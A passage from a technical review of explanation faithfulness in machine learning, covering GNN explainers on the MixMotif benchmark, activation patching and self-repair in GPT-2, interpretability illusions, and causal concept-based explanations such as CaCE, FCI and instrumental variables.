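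An explainer can give different explanations of the same prediction on different runs without being wrong, because an overdetermined prediction has several sufficient causes. An explainer that always returned the same cause would be more consistent, but users wouldn't learn about the others.

### MixMotif: can alignment expose a biased network?

Most benchmarks have only one intended cause for each label. Zhao and colleagues therefore built MixMotif, a set of artificial graphs in which a network can learn a shortcut. Each graph consists of a motif (a cycle, a house or a grid) attached to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the label is the type of motif. A parameter γ controls how strongly the motif and base are correlated. A cycle is attached to a tree with probability ⅔γ + ⅓, and the other two motifs each have a preferred base with the same probability. With γ = 0, every pairing is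 equally likely. With γ = 0.7, each motif appears on its preferred base 80 per cent of the time and on each of the others 10 per cent of the time, so a network can often predict the label from the base.

They trained one network on unbiased graphs (γ = 0) and another on biased graphs (γ = 0.7). They tuned the explainers on the unbiased network and then applied them with the same settings to the biased one. All scores in the table are out of 1.

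| | Unbiased network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbiased graphs | 0.982 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy on biased graphs | 0.978 | 0.994 |
| AUROC for the motif, PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| AUROC for the motif, PGExplainer with alignment | 0.795 | 0.266 |

Zhao and colleagues reason that the biased network no longer relies on the motif alone, so a good explainer should give the motif a lower score. The score fell to 0.266 with alignment and stayed at 0.748 without it. They conclude that PGExplainer exposed the bias only with alignment.

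The experiment shows that the aligned explainer responded to the change of network, which is a point in its favour. If the two networks use different rules, as their accuracies on unbiased graphs suggest, a faithful explainer should give different explanations for them. Plain PGExplainer gave the motif about the same score for both, which is a reason to doubt its explanations.

The score of 0.266 is much less clearly the better one for the biased network. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this network's true rationale is unknown, but they still count lower scores as better. By that standard, a random ranking, with an AUROC of 0.5, would beat plain PGExplainer. An explainer that always ranked the motif last would get a perfect score, even though the biased network can't be ignoring the motif. A network that looked only at the base would be right on 80 per cent of biased graphs and 33 per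 cent of unbiased ones, whereas this network was right on 99.4 and 76.5 per cent.

We can roughly estimate what a faithful explainer should score. Suppose the network uses the motif in some graphs, where it is always right, and the base in the rest. An accuracy of 76.5 per cent on unbiased graphs would then mean that it used the motif in about 65 per cent of them. If the aligned explainer kept its score of 0.795 on those graphs and scored zero on the others, it would average about 0.51. A score of 0.266 may therefore understate the network's reliance on the motif.

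The reported accuracies also don't fit the design. Each combination of motif and base is at most 3.3 times as common in the unbiased data as in the biased data, so a network that gets 0.6 per cent of biased graphs wrong should get at most about 2 per cent of unbiased graphs wrong. The biased network got 23.5 per cent wrong, and chance variation in a test set of 900 graphs is far too small to explain this. Either the two datasets differed in some other way or one of the numbers is incorrect. If the 99.4 per cent accuracy on biased data is right and the data followed the stated probabilities, the network classified nearly every biased graph correctly, including those whose motif and base didn't match. It would have relied mainly on the motif, and 0.748 would be the more faithful score.

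The low score might also come from settings that worked for the unbiased network but not for the biased one. The paper gives results for one network of each kind, with no repeated runs, and doesn't specify which version of alignment it used. The same results appear in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which included only the distance and anchor versions of alignment. So the result probably doesn't come from the Gaussian version, which did best in most of the other tests.

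A more direct experiment would keep a graph's motif and swap its base. If the predicted label changed, the network relied on the base for that graph, and we could check whether the explainer had ranked the base's edges higher. MixMotif would suit this experiment because its makers control both parts.

### Other uses of internal representations

Liu and colleagues mention DMR, a 2021 text method that aligns selected words with the full text in both the output and the internal features. Their own method skips this comparison and chooses the words whose representation has the largest norm, meaning the longest vector, because networks tend to respond strongly to patterns they have learned and weakly to unfamiliar input. This worked better than the usual objective on four text datasets and one graph dataset. But a long vector suggests only that the network can use a fragment, not that it did so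 for a particular prediction. Liu and colleagues also want to explain how texts relate to labels in the data, rather than why one trained model gave an output.

Another approach is to examine what the rest of the network does with an early layer's embeddings. *SliceGX* (2025) uses this idea to explain a GNN layer by layer. *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that keeps the first few layers and passes their output straight to the original predictor, the part of the network that turns embeddings into a label. The tool then searches for a subgraph that explains the prediction and checks it on both the shortened and the full network. Unlike measuring distances, this method isn't affected by differences that the predictor ignores. But the predictor was trained on embeddings from the last layer and may not work properly on those from an earlier one, so the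 tool also checks that the two networks agree on the full graph.

A self-interpretable GNN is self-consistent if it selects the same edges again when we feed its own explanation back into it. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that faithfulness is closely tied to self-consistency and that developers can train for self-consistency directly. The reasoning resembles the case for alignment. If the explanation contains everything the network relied on, the network should process it the same way as the full graph.

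Their follow-up paper, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises*, looks at why the second explanation often differs. Feeding the explanation back weakens some edges, which changes the messages that nodes receive and so changes the scores of nearby edges. On BA-2motifs, the scores that changed mostly belonged to edges outside the motif. Tai and colleagues therefore lower the score of any unstable edge:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · change) · old score),

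where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scored 0.9 and then 0.4 would drop to 0.45, below an edge that scored 0.8 both times. The correction takes only one more run of the network and made explanations agree better with the official ones.

An unstable score doesn't prove that an edge is unimportant, though. When Tai and colleagues pushed one network hard towards short explanations, the scores of the motif's own edges became unstable too, and accuracy fell from at least 95 per cent to 81 per cent. Edges with stable scores may also be unimportant. Tai and colleagues hypothesise that stable scores come from features of the edge's own nodes, and a network could score edges by those features without using them to predict the label.

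*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026) reports that many self-explainable GNNs, which have built-in explanations, can reach the best possible accuracy while giving explanations clearly unrelated to how they infer the label. It also reports that most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect this.

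## Can one network contain several mechanisms for the same output?

A network can contain several mechanisms for the same output. Researchers have found examples in models ranging from networks with six hidden neurons to large language models. This is a problem for alignment, which treats similar activations as a sign of a shared reason. We have to change activations to find out which ones the output depends on.

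### Copying activations between runs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of one component.
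2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Look at the answer. If it changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is.

Researchers can also test a whole algorithm this way. They write the algorithm as a small causal model, use it to predict the answer after each swap, and measure how often the network's output matches the prediction. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

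The copied part can be a neuron, a layer, or a direction in the activations, which is a weighted mix of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction for which copying only the value along it produces the predicted answer.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these identify only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

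They first ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that got every answer right. For these, they found an average of 536 ways per sub-network to read the neurons as logic gates that fitted their activations, or about 45,500 in total. In a separate search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

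Many of the 45,500 readings are different labels for the same numbers, so the network doesn't contain that many separate mechanisms. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, and if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes AND. Also, a sub-network that works alone may not be the one the full network relies on, just as a sufficient fragment may not be what produced a prediction. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests on the network itself.

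When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 working sub-networks. Nobody can search a large language model this way, so we don't know how many explanations would fit it.

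### Components that make up for a missing one

The evidence from language models comes mostly from ablation, which removes a component by replacing its output with zero or some other neutral value. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so encourages redundancy.

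The best-studied case is GPT-2 Small's task of completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, copy the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' individual effects.

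Gong and colleagues looked for backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already removed, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ablations in the intact model alone. The figure fell to 40 per cent when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. They also removed the main heads while holding the selected heads at their usual outputs. The margin then fell sharply, which is good evidence that the change in those heads had preserved the answer.

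Repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in several models, using a million tokens of text for one of them. For many heads in later layers, the model recovered only partly.

### Why single ablations miss causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that overdetermination and preemption bias this kind of research. Suppose two neurons feed a third, whose activation is 0.05 with neither active, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. When both are active, ablating either one lowers the third neuron's activation by about 0.05, so a researcher who ignores effects below 0.1 would discard both, even though ablating them together lowers it by about 0.95.

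In preemption, an active cause holds back a backup. Mueller says that a single ablation would find the active cause but miss the backup, which is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, as with the two smoke detectors, a single ablation misses both causes. The three name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small have a nearly perfect backup, since removing them changes the margin by only about a tenth.

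Mueller suggests ablating the components already found and retesting the rest, which is how Gong and colleagues found the backups. Another suggestion is to inject a high activation into an inactive component. In the three-neuron example, activating one input neuron from rest raises the third neuron from 0.05 to 0.95, so the input neuron's effect is easy to see. But injection shows what a component can do, which may differ from what it did on a particular input.

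Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them measurably changes the output.

### Did the backup switch on, or was it working all along?

A network can appear to repair damage when removing one component only stops another from counteracting it. Suppose one component adds 4 to the score for the right answer, and a later component subtracts a quarter of whatever the first one adds, so the total is 3. If we remove the first component, the second subtracts nothing, and the total falls by 3 instead of 4. The fall is 1 point smaller because the subtraction stopped, not because a backup component switched on.

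Some heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the name task to two of them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates this effect from other kinds of repair in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. When ten heads were ablated, 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair came from heads and layers outside the suppressing group.

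Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposing forces explain self-repair in general. They used four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They changed the signal in these neurons in steps, through zero to its opposite, rather than just deleting it. A backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise, while an opposing force should change in a straight line.

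They tested 81 later neurons and other directions, of which 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases they tested, but weaker evidence for a single explanation of all self-repair, because they chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth. In GPT-2 Small's name task, three of the ten heads the intervention could reach didn't follow the line.

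Even if Ahmad and colleagues are right, the name task needs a second source for the answer, because weakening an opposing effect can't by itself pick out "Mary". Most of the 2.57-point margin remains after the three main heads are removed, so other components must supply it. How much they were already supplying before the removal is an open question.

### Patches that use a dormant route

An interchange intervention can succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so x reaches the output only through the third.

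Running the network on 5 gives (5, 0, 5), and running it on 1 gives (1, 0, 1). We then copy only the sum of the first two values from the first run into the second. This raises the sum from 1 to 5, and the patch splits the increase equally between the two values, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, matching the first run as if the sum carried the input, but the third value is still 1. The patch has used a difference in the irrelevant first value to change the second, which never changes in normal use.

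They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They swapped the order of the two names between runs and looked for activations that record which position holds the repeated name. A successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. They tested an MLP layer, which processes each word's vector separately, and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to.

| What they copied | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
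|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its irrelevant part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, but copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output also eliminated most of the direction's effect. Such parts are easy to find because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768.

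In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They calculate that the third value in the tiny network, which actually carries the signal, would also fail the test in the table's third row. After they remove the irrelevant part of that value's direction, their patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. But they leave the remaining direction shorter than one unit. They say that rescaling it to one unit, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the problem worse, but it brings the output to exactly 5. The third value then passes the test, but so does the misleading sum, because a network with one output has only one relevant direction left once the irrelevant part is removed. They are therefore right that the test fails in the tiny network, but for a different reason than they give. This problem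 doesn't carry over to an MLP layer with 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues object that changing 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's answers is effectively no finding, since the model gets 91.6 per cent right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one of them can matter without changing it. The −8 per cent result for the whole layer is more informative than either argument, because it suggests that the network didn't use this layer to pass on the position. Wu and colleagues add that a confirmed case would reveal "latent causal structure". Finding such structure is useful to someone who wants to control a model, but a route that was inactive when the model produced its original answer can't explain that answer.

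Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the tiny network, copying all three hidden values raises the output by 4. The most effective single direction raises it by 8.3, and the rest lowers it by 4.3.

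DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. On film reviews in one small language model, it moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places where copying the whole activation had no reliable positive effect. DAS produced an effect at 4,300 of them, though usually a small one. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole activation. Their check can still miss a dormant route whose effect is the right size. In the tiny network, for example, the misleading sum raises the output by exactly 4, the same as copying everything.

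### Activations that never occur naturally

Copying part of an activation can also create a combination that no real input produces, which is another distribution shift, this time inside the network. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such shifts with three common methods, including a version of DAS. Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others activate units that are normally inactive.

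In one example, a layer has three units that stay at zero unless their input is positive, and a positive total means class A. The researchers took two natural activations from each class and added the average difference between the classes to the class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
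| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network assigns both changed activations to class A, but it assigns the first only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. This weakens the intervention's apparent confirmation that the average difference is what separates the classes.

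Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if we move the changed activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused the effect. However, that point is the average of the two A activations, and the network gives it a total of zero as well. A point between two natural activations isn't necessarily natural, so this correction could also remove a real effect.

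They also trained DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones that have the intended properties. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the shift from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller shift doesn't rule out hidden routes.

### One embedding, several possible reasons

None of these experiments used a GNN, but they show why close embeddings are weak evidence of a single rationale. In the XOR network, even identical activations were compatible with thousands of interpretations. In self-repair, backup heads can restore an output after the main heads are removed, so an embedding near the end of a network could stay almost the same even though different components produced it. Comparing earlier layers might reveal the difference, which is another reason to align all layers.

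Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the model's own. This is stricter than requiring only that the outputs match. But the definition doesn't distinguish between algorithms that match equally well, and a fragment's embedding doesn't specify an algorithm.

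An interchange intervention could help settle which phrase mattered in the review of *Sweet Home Alabama*. We could replace "win some hearts" with a neutral phrase, run the network on this version, and copy the vectors for those words into the run on the original review. We should do this at an early layer, before message passing has spread the information to other words. If the label changes, the phrase was necessary for the original label. If it doesn't, we could do the same for "win academy awards", and then for both phrases together. If the label changes only when we replace both, either phrase was enough, and the review has no single rationale for an explainer to find.

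## What happens when the relevant causes are not among the model's inputs?

Confounding returns when the causes we care about aren't inputs we can set. An explanation may use concepts, meaning properties that people can name, such as "has a beard". An image classifier receives only pixels, so a beard affects its output only by changing them. But people with beards also differ from others in ways that change other pixels, and the classifier may respond to those instead. Hidden causes create a different problem for models whose inputs are recorded features, such as a pupil's hours of tutoring. A correct explanation of such a model can still mislead us about the world, because a hidden cause may affect both the feature and the outcome, as hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings.

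### A beard that does nothing

Half the people in a fictional set of portraits are men. Forty per cent of the men have beards and 50 per cent wear ties, independently of each other. None of the women have beards, and 10 per cent wear ties. A model f does not use beards, and gives a probability of 0.9 that a person is a manager if the picture shows a tie and 0.2 if it doesn't.

Everyone with a beard is a man, so half of them wear ties and f's average output for them is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The people without beards are 37.5 per cent men and 62.5 per cent women, so 25 per cent of them wear ties and the average is 0.375. Beards therefore seem to raise the output by 0.175, although shaving them off would not change it. Sex is the confounder, because it affects both beards and ties.

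If someone had recorded the ties, we could make the comparison separately for pictures with and without them, and the difference would disappear. But a list of concepts rarely covers everything a model responds to. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* that holding the pixels fixed can't replace recording the concepts, because concepts act through the pixels. With every pixel fixed, the output can't change, so even the tie would seem to have no effect.

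### Editing the image

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average change in the output when we add a concept to an image instead of removing it, and leave everything else alone:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where C is the concept and I is the image. In the portraits, the effect is 0 for beards and 0.7 for ties.

Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of a single coloured bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. When they redrew each bar in the other colour, the predictions stayed the same, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero.

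TCAV, a popular concept-based explainer from 2018, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. TCAV finds a direction in a network's activations that separates images with a concept from images without it. Its score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for the class. In the biased data, a direction that separates green from red also separates vertical from horizontal well, so the colour score may reflect orientation. When the colours were balanced across the two classes, TCAV gave colour a score of zero.

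Adding a bicycle to a street photograph is harder than redrawing a bar, so for such cases Goyal and colleagues train a variational auto-encoder to generate pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They concede that the generator can also learn the confounding, for example by adding cars when it should add only bicycles. In the portraits, a generator that copied the data would draw ties on half of the bearded people and a quarter of the others, and the estimated effect of a beard would again be 0.175.

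### Learning a causal graph from annotated images

An auditor may have no way to edit images realistically and no access to a model's insides. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, which a journal published in 2025, propose a method that needs only annotated images and the model's predictions for them. It uses an existing algorithm called FCI, which allows for unrecorded common causes:

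1. Connect every concept to every other concept and to the prediction Ŷ.
2. Remove a connection if its two ends are independent, either overall or among images that agree on some of the other concepts.
3. Use the pattern of independences to work out the directions of the remaining connections. The user supplies one fact, that the prediction can't change what is in the image.

The edge between a concept Z and the prediction then has one of these forms.

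| Edge | Meaning | What a user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction | Changing Z would change some predictions |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause, but an unrecorded common cause affects both | Changing Z would do nothing, and the list of concepts lacks something relevant |
| Z ○→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or there is an unrecorded common cause, or both | Z may matter |
| No edge | Z and the prediction are independent, at least once some other concepts are fixed | Z has no direct effect, though it may act through another listed concept |

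Sani and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of circles, triangles, and vertical and horizontal bars. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the bars. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely, so triangles were associated with the output without affecting it. Among images with no circle, triangles appeared in 12 per cent of those without a horizontal bar and 55 per cent of those with one. Sani and colleagues then left horizontal bars out of the list of concepts, as an annotator might by mistake.

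FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and returned triangle ↔ Ŷ. It could rule out triangles as a cause because circles also made triangles more likely. If triangles affected the output, images with circles would get different outputs on average than images without them. They didn't, so the association between triangles and the output had to come from something unrecorded.

This conclusion depends on someone having annotated the circles. Without those annotations, the data would fit either explanation, and FCI could return only triangle ○→ Ŷ. The method also gives no effect sizes, and its edges describe the model's behaviour in general, not why it made a particular prediction.

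In the first of two experiments on real images, Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort bird photographs into nine groups, and it reached 87 per cent accuracy. They condensed 312 annotations per bird into 26 concepts and ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data. They name size, eye colour and bill shape as the most stable causes or possible causes, but a figure caption in the same paper lists wing shape and wing pattern. The stability score also counts Z → Ŷ and Z ○→ Ŷ edges together, so a concept could get a high score without FCI ever identifying it as a definite cause.

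The second experiment used 239 chest X-rays and a network that detected pneumonia with about 75 per cent accuracy. Of seven findings taken from radiologists' reports, FCI most often connected three to the output: collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia. But they had chosen healthy controls with no reported findings, so each of the seven could appear only in a pneumonia image. Any finding common enough would be associated with the output of a reasonably accurate classifier, so the three may have stood out because they are common in pneumonia patients rather than because the network detects them.

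Concepts allow finer distinctions than pixel scores. Sani and colleagues ran two widely used attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, on the same networks. When pixel scores highlight a wing, the user can't tell whether its shape or its pattern mattered, whereas the causal graph has a separate node for each.

They also argue that hidden confounding can give a Shapley value of zero to a concept that matters. In their example, the prediction is μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂, and the analyst hasn't recorded Z₃. They calculate the score of Z₁ as

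(z₁ − E[Z₁]) · (μ₀z₃ + μ₁),

which is zero whenever z₁ is average. But the formula contains z₃, a value that this analyst doesn't have. The calculation holds Z₃ fixed, whereas in the analyst's records Z₃ would vary along with Z₁. Hidden causes can cancel out a real effect, but this example doesn't demonstrate it.

### Edits that follow a causal model

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, return to editing images and add a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. Their explanations give a probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a concept would change an image's label, given that the image lacks the concept and has a certain label.

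One test of the framework used StarGAN, an image generator, to edit photographs from CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 annotated photographs of celebrities. A classifier judged whether the people in them were young. Among people it classified as young who didn't have grey hair, making their hair grey switched the label to "old" with probability 0.32. The probability was 0.58 for men and 0.18 for women. Adding glasses almost never switched the label.

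Another classifier labeled people as attractive or unattractive. For young women without makeup whom it had labeled unattractive, adding makeup switched the label with probability 0.35 if nothing else changed. The probability rose to 0.41 if makeup could also change how the nose and eyebrows looked, as the causal model assumed. The higher figure depends on both the classifier and the causal model, and a large language model helped choose the directions of the causal model's arrows.

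Bjøru and colleagues compared their results with TCAV's. Adding arched eyebrows to young women switched the label to "attractive" with probability only 0.03, although the TCAV score was 0.995. These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because TCAV counts every image for which the model's score for "attractive" rises, however slightly. The results for removing arched eyebrows from men are harder to reconcile. Removing them switched the label to "attractive" with probability 0.21 for young men, but by TCAV's measure, a small step in that direction raised the model's score for only 1 per cent of men.

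Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV's scores reflect correlated concepts. But the generator may have changed more than the eyebrows. Adding stubble to young women's faces switched the label to "attractive" with probability 0.14, which is odd if stubble was the only change. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can make people look younger when it is supposed to leave age unchanged. Running the generator with every concept unchanged and counting the labels that switch would measure such side effects.

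### A benchmark with known counterfactuals

If we only have estimates of a concept's true effect, we can't easily tell whether the explainer or the estimate is wrong. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this by writing the causal model themselves and generating texts from it. Their three datasets cover disease detection, the screening of CVs and the prediction of workplace violence. They create each pair of texts as follows:

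1. Draw values for the concepts from the equations of the causal model.
2. Have a language model write a text from these values, a template based on real text and a description of the supposed writer.
3. Change one concept and update the concepts that depend on it. Keep the template, the writer and all random draws the same, and have the language model write the text again.
4. Run the model under study on both texts. The difference between its outputs is the effect that an explainer should report.

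An earlier benchmark, CEBaB, relied on people to rewrite restaurant reviews and covered only four concepts, whereas Toker and colleagues can generate as many pairs as they want. But changing one word of a prompt may also lead a language model to change unrelated phrases, and the measured effect then includes the response to those phrases. Toker and colleagues treat the language model as part of the causal model, which makes the effects correct by definition. Someone interested only in the effect of a candidate's race might still want to exclude accidental changes in wording.

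Toker and colleagues also propose a measure called order-faithfulness, which is how often an explainer correctly identifies the larger of two effects. If changing one concept raises the output by 0.3 and changing another raises it by 0.1, scores of 30 and 10 count as correct, just as the exact numbers would. This is useful for explainers whose scores have no natural scale. But scores of −1 and −3 would also count as correct, although they suggest that both changes lower the output, so the measure needs a separate check on signs. Toker and colleagues also report the distance between the scores and the true effects.

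Toker and colleagues used five models to test several kinds of explainers. Matching methods, which estimate a concept's effect by comparing a text with similar texts that have a different value for the concept, performed best overall. They worked best when similarity was measured using the representations of a network fine-tuned on the same dataset, though even they left much room for improvement. The benchmark also showed that fine-tuned models could track the effects built into the data, while the outputs of some large language models, including GPT-4o, barely changed when demographic concepts changed. Toker and colleagues think training meant to reduce bias may be the reason. An explainer that relied on correlations in the data could miss this difference between models.

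### Instrumental variables and hidden causes in tables

In the experiment with shapes, circles helped because they affected triangles and had no other connection to the output. Such a variable, called an instrumental variable or instrument, can reveal an effect despite hidden common causes. In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2021), Bahadori and Heckerman apply this idea to concept-based explanations, using the class label as the instrument in a two-stage regression meant to remove confounding information from the concepts. Sani and colleagues class this among the methods that need access to a network's middle layers, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

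The same technique works on tables of recorded features. Imagine a school that gives out free tutoring by lottery. Half of the pupils win, half of the pupils are motivated, and the two are unrelated. Motivation isn't in the records, but it affects both tutoring and exam scores:

hours = 4 × lottery + 2 × motivation

score = 50 + hours + 10 × motivation

| Lottery | Motivation | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
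| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 62 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 54 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 66 |

An hour of tutoring really adds 1 point. But a linear model fitted to hours and scores gives 52 + 2 × hours, because pupils who take more tutoring are also more motivated. A two-stage regression corrects this:

1. Predict the hours from the lottery alone. Winners average 5 hours and losers average 1. These predictions contain nothing about motivation, because the lottery is random.
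2. Fit the scores to the predicted hours. Winners average 60 points and losers average 56, so 4 extra hours add 4 points. The corrected model is 55 + hours.

In *Data-faithful Feature Attribution*, Sun, Xia and Liu (2024) use instrumental variables to train a model without the confounded part, then compute feature attributions for that model. They report that, on both synthetic and real data, these attributions are a more robust account of how the features contributed to the outcome. Synthetic data provide the clearer test, because the true contributions are rarely known for real data.

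Their method explains a new, corrected model and aims to explain the process that generated the data. For a pupil with 6 hours of tutoring, 3 more than average, the marginal Shapley value of tutoring is 6 points in the original model and 3 in the corrected one. Someone deciding whether to pay for tutoring needs the corrected value. But if the school uses the original model to predict results, the original value is the faithful explanation of its predictions.

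The school also has a reason to keep the original model, which predicts better, with a mean squared error of 20 compared with 25 for the corrected model. Hours of tutoring carry some information about motivation, which the correction discards. Sun and colleagues accurately call their attributions "data-faithful", but the attributions are not faithful to the model in use.

The correction can also go wrong. Suppose winning the lottery gives pupils confidence that adds 2 points to their scores, whether or not they attend the tutoring. Winners would then score 6 points more than losers on average, and the method would estimate that each hour of tutoring adds 1.5 points, a mistake that no one could detect from these records.

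### How a wrong assumption would show

Each method depends on assumptions that can fail, and some failures are easier to detect than others.

| Method | Main assumptions | Possible signs of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Causal concept effect with a generator | The generator changes the chosen concept and nothing else | Annotators find other changes in the edited images |
| Causal graph learned with FCI | Independent variables have no causal link, as opposed to effects that cancel out, and the annotations are accurate | Edges differ between resamples, or edited images give results that contradict the graph |
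| Edits that follow a causal model | The causal model is right, and the listed concepts are independent of everything left out | Other plausible causal models give different probabilities |
| Instrumental variables | The instrument affects the feature, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the feature | The instrument barely changes the feature, or two instruments give different effects |

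The assumption about independent variables in the second row is also called "faithfulness" in work on causal graphs, but it is unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful to a model.

Some of these signs are weaker than they look. Bjøru and colleagues calculate the range of probabilities that fit their data, which for makeup runs from 0.40 to 0.44. The range allows for different equations but assumes one causal diagram, so it would stay narrow even if an arrow in the diagram pointed the wrong way. Two valid instruments can also give different estimates, for example if one lottery reaches pupils who benefit more from tutoring.

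Sani and colleagues suggest a more direct check for image classifiers, in which realistic X-rays are generated with and without fluid around the lung and the classifier is run on both. Users of Google's image-labelling service did something similar by hand. The service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", and when they lightened the skin in the image, the label changed to "monocular". One crude edit can't establish how the service treats skin colour in general, but it tests the model that people were using. No edit to a model's input could test the claim that an hour of tutoring adds 1 point. To test that, the school would have to assign tutoring hours at random and compare the pupils' scores.

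## Can attributions reveal that a model relies on a confounded feature?

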